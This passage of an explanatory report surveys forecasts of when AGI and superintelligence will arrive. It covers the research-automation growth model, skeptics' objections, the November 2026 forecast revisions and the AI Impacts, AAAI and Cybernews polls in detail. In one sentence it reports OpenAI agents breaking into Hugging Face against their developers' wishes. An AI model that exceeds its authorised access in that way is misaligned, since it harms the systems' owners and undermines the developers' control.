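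Even when AI writes most of the code, somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this judgment "research taste" and often name it as the main thing AI lacks. Chan and colleagues cite some early evidence that the gap is closing. In some situations, AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

AI systems that do research can also be copied, which is why full automation would matter so much. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what might take a person a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the authors say this figure could be ten times too high or too low. Leading companies now employ thousands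 of researchers. The calculation assumes that AI at the level of a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

### Whether the loop would accelerate

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the contest between these two effects with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

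Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A because better software provides more research labor. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and fades if r is below 1.

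An earlier study of three areas of AI research produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With that study's averages (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

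This calculation is much less certain than its precise result makes it look. The 90% ranges for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of these include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on that growth, in which case the true r would be lower. But the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The equation has been tested only on growth of a few percent a year.

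A shortage of computing power could stop the loop even if r is high. Researchers have to run experiments to test new ideas, and an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite finds that a software-only explosion is impossible if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments must grow that much. Other possible obstacles are a shortage of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take three months or more regardless of the researchers' skill. Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has "not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", but that the newest systems are probably approaching it.

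Two theoretical papers differ on how hard the threshold is to cross. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed one another, with higher economic output funding more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a "singularity" within six years, which in the paper's mathematics means growth heading to infinity in a finite time.

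In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds this kind of growth harder to reach than such models imply. Growth can head to infinity only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, progress could still be faster than exponential without a vertical takeoff. Ord's result limits the most extreme versions of the argument, but AGI before 2030 remains possible because systems could pass human ability long before growth became infinite.

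### Why others expect a later date

LeCun objects that large language models learn mainly from text, which holds only a small part of what people know about the world. A child learns to predict what will happen if she pushes a cup off a table by watching and acting. LeCun calls this kind of internal prediction a "world model" and thinks a machine needs one to plan and act sensibly in new situations. He has proposed training systems on video and other sensory data to predict what happens next in abstract terms, without reproducing every detail. Li makes a related case for what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three dimensions.

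One part of LeCun's case is that errors build up as a language model generates a long answer, which should make long chains of reasoning unreliable. The 2026 results count against this. Models now complete programming tasks that take people a day or more. The blogger Mowshowitz also reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the proof stands, it is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument.

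None of this tests LeCun's claim about the physical world. In mathematics and programming, the symbols are the subject matter, so a system can do well without knowing how objects behave. LeCun has responded to similar successes with this argument. Robots also lag well behind. But his objection carries less weight against definitions of AGI that leave out physical work, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. It also doesn't rule out a feedback loop in AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers.

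Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focuses on reliability. He argues that language models make confident, unpredictable errors because they reproduce statistical patterns without a stable understanding of facts and rules. He thinks more data and computing power won't fix this, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. He dismissed the AI 2027 scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. His bet, with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, covers tasks such as writing long programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

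METR's figures support Marcus on the present state of the technology. The tasks that Claude Mythos Preview could complete with 80% success were about a fifth as long as those it could complete with 50% success, and one failure in five is still too many for most professional work. But the task length at 80% success has been growing too. At the recent rate of doubling, it trails the length at 50% by about seven months, which would make unreliability a temporary problem. The comparison doesn't cover success rates of 99% or better, which many jobs require.

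The Riemann proof would fit Marcus's view of how AI should work. In 2025 he argued that the gains models made by using code and other symbolic tools vindicated the hybrid approach he had always recommended, and Lean is such a tool. The proof wouldn't support his case for a late date, though, because it would mean that developers have already started to supply the part he says is missing.

In October 2025, Karpathy said that AI agents lack several abilities a human employee has, and that fixing this would take about a decade. One is continual learning, which lets a new employee remember what you told her last week and get better at the job. A model starts each task with the same knowledge unless someone gives it notes or retrains it. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Barto, makes a more basic objection. He says language models learn to imitate what people write, but have no goals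 in the world and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

Later events suggest that Karpathy underestimated how useful agents could be without continual learning, and he effectively admitted this when he reversed his position two months later. The growing share of research done by Anthropic's systems supports the same conclusion. But it doesn't show that those systems can learn continually, an ability Hassabis still listed as missing in April 2026. People who agree that this ability is missing can still disagree by years about how long it will take to develop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that the gap limits what AI can do at work, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long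 Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes him predicting AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by then.

Chollet judges a system by how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. In a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. By that standard, a program that has practiced a task millions of times shows skill but not necessarily intelligence. His ARC tests use small visual puzzles that most people can solve from a few examples. He has added harder versions as models improved on the earlier ones.

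That sequence is evidence against the claim that these models can't adapt at all, and Chollet accepted this when he shortened his estimate. Solving an open mathematical problem would be further evidence, because the answer could not have been in the training data. His question about efficiency remains, because a system that needs enormous amounts of computing power or practice on similar puzzles has not matched a person who needs three examples. Chollet suggests that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI, which no single high score can show.

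### The reversals of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of one report. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm.

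Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, also returned to 2027, less than a year after telling the public that "around 2030" was more likely. All the project's forecasters now expect an AI in 2027 that can take over AI research. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

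Paul Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development, according to Dwarkesh Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's account. In Toronto, Christiano pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. That incident is good evidence that systems can act against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence of how soon they will surpass people. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence.

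Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote on the military news site Defense One on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. On 3 October, a month before METR's report, Hinton had written that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

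METR's finding is a fairly weak basis for such large revisions. Its researchers would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and the lower end of that range would be unremarkable. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which suit AI better than most work does. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Outsiders can't check the central estimate, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

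Mowshowitz instead argues that forecasters should have revised their forecasts months sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of this acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Todd (2026) offers some support for the view that forecasters had been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts, Todd included, had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic.

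The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late usually doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. METR did not study that step, which may require data from fields where experiments are slow or success is hard to define. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, the pace would depend more on new hardware, which takes years to build, than the software-only argument assumes.

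The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often bundled together: that AI research will be automated within a few years, that superintelligence will arrive soon afterwards, and that society will then be transformed rapidly. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for the first claim. Anthropic's figures and METR's estimate bear on it directly, though outsiders can't verify them. Support for the second is mostly theoretical, and LeCun, Karpathy and Chollet each give a reason why superintelligence might take longer.

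The remaining disagreement can be smaller than the dates suggest. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo in late November, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes their positions. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Their central dates are much further apart, with Erdil's median for full automation at 2040 and Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

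## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers, 2016 to 2024

Most AI researchers never publish a forecast, so polls are the main evidence of what the wider field expects. The early polls were small. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the participants who answered thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI, most of whom expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported on a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom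 defined the term as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term.

### Who received the questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four larger surveys since 2016, all led by Katja Grace. It invites people who recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert.

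| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the top conferences in machine learning. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added a third, ICLR, along with AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked. The extra venues don't seem to have changed the results, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample.

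AI Impacts collected the fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and discarded the 23% of replies that came from people it had invited by mistake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on warnings from laboratory staff, gives the same date and about the same response rate. In 2023 the team had also searched for addresses outside the papers, so some of that year's replies may have come from the wrong people too.

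Every round has included questions on both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The wording has stayed nearly constant, so the rounds are comparable. AI Impacts assigns most questions at random, so no respondent sees the whole questionnaire. In 2023, it obtained 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

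### The dates in each round

The table shows the year by which the combined forecast of each round reaches a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe that forecast as 37 years away, which, counted from summer 2022, is summer 2059.

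The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, by one year between 2016 and 2022, 13 years in the roughly fourteen months to October 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in what researchers expect.

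The FAOL date is less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and has since moved 66 years earlier. When a combined forecast takes a century to reach 50%, it rises very slowly, so a small change in people's answers can move the date by decades.

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers from respondents who had named a year directly, using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference this large would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and one in 200 for FAOL. The test doesn't show why researchers changed their minds. ChatGPT and two well-publicized open letters on AI safety came out between the surveys, so respondents may have been reacting to new evidence, a new public mood, or both.

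In 2023 respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a website that processes payments, would become feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. Among the 32 tasks that appeared in identical form in 2022, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, which is notable because respondents expected most of these tasks to be feasible within ten years.

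Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought forward the date when they expected machines to be able to do everything (HLMI). Yet they moved 15 of the 18 tasks in the first survey to later dates and only the other three to earlier ones. They also expected machines to take longer to match truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, though they moved the date for AI researchers earlier. People who worked out the HLMI date from the tasks it contains would be unlikely to answer this way, so many respondents may instead be going by a general sense of how fast AI is moving.

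### From thousands of answers to one year

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and then average the curves. The published date is the year when the average crosses 50%. Each curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly.

The published date is the median of the averaged curve, which can be very different from the median of the individual respondents' dates. It is easy to mistake for the typical researcher's own 50% year, for instance when Sarma and colleagues call 2047 the median of the 2023 survey.

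An example with three people shows how different. Exponential curves are the simplest kind of gamma curve, with a shape parameter of one. If a person's own 50% point is m years away, the probability they give to HLMI within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>

Suppose one person's 50% point is 10 years away and the other two people's are 100 years away. After 46 years, the first person's curve has reached 96% and the other two have reached 27% each, for an average of 50%, so the published date would be about 46 years away. None of the three gave a date close to that, and the median of their dates is 100 years away.

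The method can also favor late dates. If two people say 10 years and one says 100, the average crosses 50% after about 17 years, later than the majority expects. In both cases a minority pulls the combined date toward its view. The 2042 date could therefore be close to what most researchers think, or it could be a compromise between a group that expects HLMI within a decade or so and another that doesn't expect it this century.

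Individual forecasts varied widely in 2022 and 2023. The published confidence band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 because more people replied. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading the narrower band as a sign that researchers were starting to agree.

Optimists have even more influence on the early part of the curve. In the example with one optimist, the average reaches 10% after four years, and the optimist accounts for about four-fifths of that. Similarly, a substantial part of the 10% chance by 2027 in the 2023 round may come from a minority who thought HLMI was very close, though people often quote the figure as if the typical researcher had given it.

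To include "never" answers in the 2023 curve, Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years, which keeps those respondents' probabilities near zero at any date of practical interest. If 5% of respondents answered "never" throughout, the other 95% would need an average probability of about 53% for the group average to reach 50%.

A single year hides all of this, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the curve instead. Treating tasks and occupations together, it says experts give a 20% chance that automating all of them will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote than 2047, but it shows the respondents' uncertainty much better.

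### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents estimate how many years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed-years" version, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gets one version, chosen at random, for all the timing questions, and the published dates combine answers to both versions.

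In 2023 the two versions of the question gave different answers, though they should agree because both measure points on the same curve. People who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040, while people who named probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, or about 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

This framing effect is larger than the 13-year drop, but it can't have caused the drop, because AI Impacts splits respondents evenly between the two versions. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates was three years earlier than the combined 2022 estimate. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any of the dates, because the change between rounds can still be real if the wording pushes answers later by a similar amount each time.

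The method may contribute to the gap. Respondents asked to name years state a 50% date directly, but those asked for probabilities never state one if they give HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years, so their date has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

The other explanation is that some respondents misunderstood the question. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found 206 people who gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which is impossible because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Some answers added up to exactly 100, which suggests that those people were dividing 100% between separate periods. Someone making this mistake might enter 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, meaning a 50% chance within 20 years, but the analysis counts this as a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100 only if the same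 person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, so some of these mistakes probably remain. Nobody has shown how much of the effect they explain.

### Tasks against occupations

Forecasts change even more when the question asks about occupations instead of tasks. In 2024 the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which ought to be close, were still 56 years apart.

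Researchers now expect both HLMI and FAOL much sooner, but the two forecasts still conflict. Although the gap between them has shrunk from 104 years in 2022, it has grown in relative terms since 2016. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and about four times as far away in 2024, at 74 years against 18.

Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions besides the subject. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That should make HLMI look somewhat closer, but it could explain a gap of half a century only if respondents thought a severe setback was very likely. The second difference seems a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents answer questions about particular jobs, the last of which asks them to name an existing job they think will be among the last that machines can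 do. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate, and put a date on it, has a distant year in mind when asked about all jobs. People who answer the HLMI question are not prompted to think of the hardest case, and may read "every task" as closer to "most tasks".

If that is the explanation, it isn't clear which answer is better. Thinking about the hardest job is a reasonable way to answer a question about all jobs, which would favor the later date. But dwelling on one hard job could also make people overestimate how long everything will take. The surveys don't show which date is better, so quoting only 2042 or only 2098 leaves out half of what the researchers answered.

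A third method in the 2023 survey produced a date close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If a researcher has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the field covered a third of the distance in that time, it would cover the rest in another 20 years at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

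This estimate also has weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. It assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for acceleration would shorten the estimate. But each projection covers a single area, and HLMI requires progress in all of them, so the slowest areas would determine the date.

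### What researchers expect after HLMI

None of these dates refers to superintelligence. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI, which is relevant to the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. In one question, it presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

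The same researchers gave a median probability of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically worldwide within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would within 30. Their median probabilities for AI vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30. The typical published researcher therefore expected at least several years, and quite possibly decades, between HLMI and superintelligence.

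These medians were the same in both surveys, and also in 2016, except that the 60% figure was then 50%. Researchers changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive, but hardly at all about how fast progress would be afterward. Most respondents didn't believe that superintelligence would follow HLMI within a year or two, so the surveys' 2042 date doesn't imply superintelligence by 2044.

### The people who did not answer

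Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 did not reply. Response rates have fallen in every round, though they are not unusual for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

A normal response rate doesn't rule out non-response bias, the error that arises when people who reply differ from people who don't. A low rate makes any such difference matter more. Suppose the tenth of researchers who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, while the rest would have said 40%. The true average would then be 41%, and the 50% date would be several years later than 2042. The published dates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that researchers who didn't reply think much like those who did.

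AI Impacts has done more than most pollsters to get a representative sample. Its invitation to the 2023 survey described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, and when the first group replied much more often, it offered the money to everybody. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering a question, but 95% of those who started it finished.

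In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers criticisms of the surveys and describes a comparison between people who replied and people who didn't. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and tended to expect HLMI sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the published date slightly earlier.

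Demographic checks can't detect whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. Researchers who think AGI is a silly concept may have been less likely to respond than those who think about it every day. Only 7.6% of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample.

The most convincing check concerns risk rather than dates. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found that their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was the same as that of all respondents. This is good evidence that worried people did not produce that result. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because interest in timelines and worry about AI don't always go together.

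In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining the survey. Twelve did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is, but their answers confirm that some researchers decline because of their views.

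In the FAQ, Grace is also defending surveys that she runs. The 2023 round had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two organizations that support work on AI risk. Grace writes that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can check the analysis because the anonymized answers from 2023 are public. Grace also concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and says readers should treat them as rough estimates.

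### Missing laboratories and old answers

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the fourth round of its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier laboratories. Invitations go only to researchers who have published at certain venues, and these companies have published less and less there in recent years.

If laboratory staff share their leaders' expectations, including them would bring the HLMI date forward, but perhaps not by much. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample, the survey missed all of them, and they would on average give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042. Adding them would raise the combined probability for that year from 50% to 54%. The average curve in the 2023 forecast rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so the 50% date would move about two years earlier.

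The absence of laboratory staff matters more for the knowledge it leaves out than for the number of people. A survey that weights everyone equally can't account for some respondents having used systems that others haven't seen. Researchers outside the laboratories have to judge progress from released products and published papers, which can trail the companies' internal work by months. Including more laboratory staff would add their knowledge of that work, but also their financial interests.

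The delay in publication is a more serious problem for anyone using the 2042 date now. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, and until then people writing about the subject had to rely on even older ones. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2047 date from October 2023 as the most recent result from a large survey of experts.

Respondents to the fourth round had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026, METR's measurement of software tasks lasting 16 hours or more, or its report on faster research at Anthropic. The survey trend may be a poor guide to how their forecasts have changed since. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, and another two years at that pace would bring it to about 2033, but it had hardly moved in the six years before 2022. Several well-known forecasters also moved to later dates during 2025 before returning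 to earlier ones in 2026. Published researchers may have done the same, or may have reacted more slowly in both directions.

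## Other polls, and how the choice of respondents changes the answer

Two polls from 2026 are more recent than any AI Impacts survey, but they are small. One covers leaders in AI safety, and the other covers AI researchers whom the news site Cybernews questioned online. An older and larger poll by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), concerns whether today's methods can lead to AGI at all.

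### What AAAI's respondents doubted

AAAI published its poll in March 2025, in a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The society opened the questionnaire to its whole community, so the 475 people who replied were volunteers, not a random sample. Two-thirds of them worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

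AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question didn't mention a date, so the 76% can include both researchers who expect a new method to deliver AGI by 2030 and researchers who expect nothing before 2150. Fortune (2025) presented the figure as support for LeCun's skepticism, in contrast to the early dates predicted by Altman and Amodei. The figure supports LeCun's doubts about scaling, but it is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

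Some press accounts misdescribed the AAAI survey. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted scaling up large language models, but AAAI had asked about all current approaches. Gizmodo wrote that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. Those researchers were survey respondents, not the panel, and a person can doubt that a method will be enough without thinking it is a mistake.

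The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 people either, because AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. If between 31% and 55% chose the AGI questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, not the 361 that Live Science's version implies. In the chapter on embodied systems, AAAI warns that the people who picked that topic were self-selected.

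AI has improved a great deal since then. In 2025 an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by May 2026 METR was measuring software tasks of 16 hours or more. Whether this counts against the 76% depends on what they meant by current approaches. Developers have scaled up their models, but have also changed how they train them and connected them to tools such as the proof checker Lean. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning. They could see the recent results as progress toward that mixture.

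AAAI has since followed up its poll with a discussion. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a December 2025 video in which members of the report team talk about AGI.

### The safety leaders' poll

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Its organizers polled the attendees in February 2026, before the event, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. They were asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance that "we will have developed AGI". The poll defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". The rest of the definition follows the AI Impacts question on full automation of labor (FAOL).

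The median answer was 2033 and the mean was 2034. Answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. Only 22% gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, but 73% gave it at least an even chance by 2035. Forty-eight people also named a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030. Several respondents said that physical jobs had pushed their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

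The safety leaders agreed with one another far more than published researchers do. By one rough reading of a chart from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the years by which the middle half of researchers gave full automation a 50% chance ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. But people can agree on a central year without being confident in it. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2165.

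### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the 103 participants had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. The entry requirement was lower than for the AI Impacts surveys because preprints, which authors can post before other scientists review them, also counted. Forty-five participants came from Europe, 27 from Asia and 22 from North America.

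Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Another 3.9% thought it impossible. If the remaining respondents expected it later, the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031.

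On methods, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough.

The answers on timing and methods are hard to reconcile. In whole numbers, 68 people said AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 participants, at least 19 must have said both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, which would be consistent. But 23 people said AGI exists and only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three people said AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough. About six people also said superintelligence already exists, although Cybernews defined it as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range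 of fields. Some respondents were either interpreting the definitions loosely or answering quickly.

A sample of 103 would be imprecise even if Cybernews had drawn it perfectly. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 8 percentage points for the 22.3% who say AGI exists, which gives a range of 14% to 30%. For the 52.4% who want a breakthrough, it is nearly 10 points, a range of 43% to 62%, so the poll can't establish that a majority of AI researchers hold this view. For the 22 North Americans, the margin could be as large as 21 points, which makes the poll almost useless for comparing regions.

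These margins assume that every AI researcher was equally likely to take part. If researchers who think AGI exists were twice as likely to answer as the others, a result of 22.3% would mean a true share of about 12.5%, which is outside the calculated range. Recruiting 10,000 participants in the same way would shrink the margin to less than one point, but the poll would still show about 22%. Playtech's account gives no response rate, so readers can't judge how much this bias might add to the usual margin of error.

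### Who, when and under which definition

Two polls can give different dates for AGI because they surveyed different people, ran at different times, or defined AGI differently. Comparing them can show the effect of one of these differences only if the polls match on the other two.

| Comparison | Results | People | Time | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023 and 2024, HLMI | 2047 and 2042 | Same kind | Different | Same |
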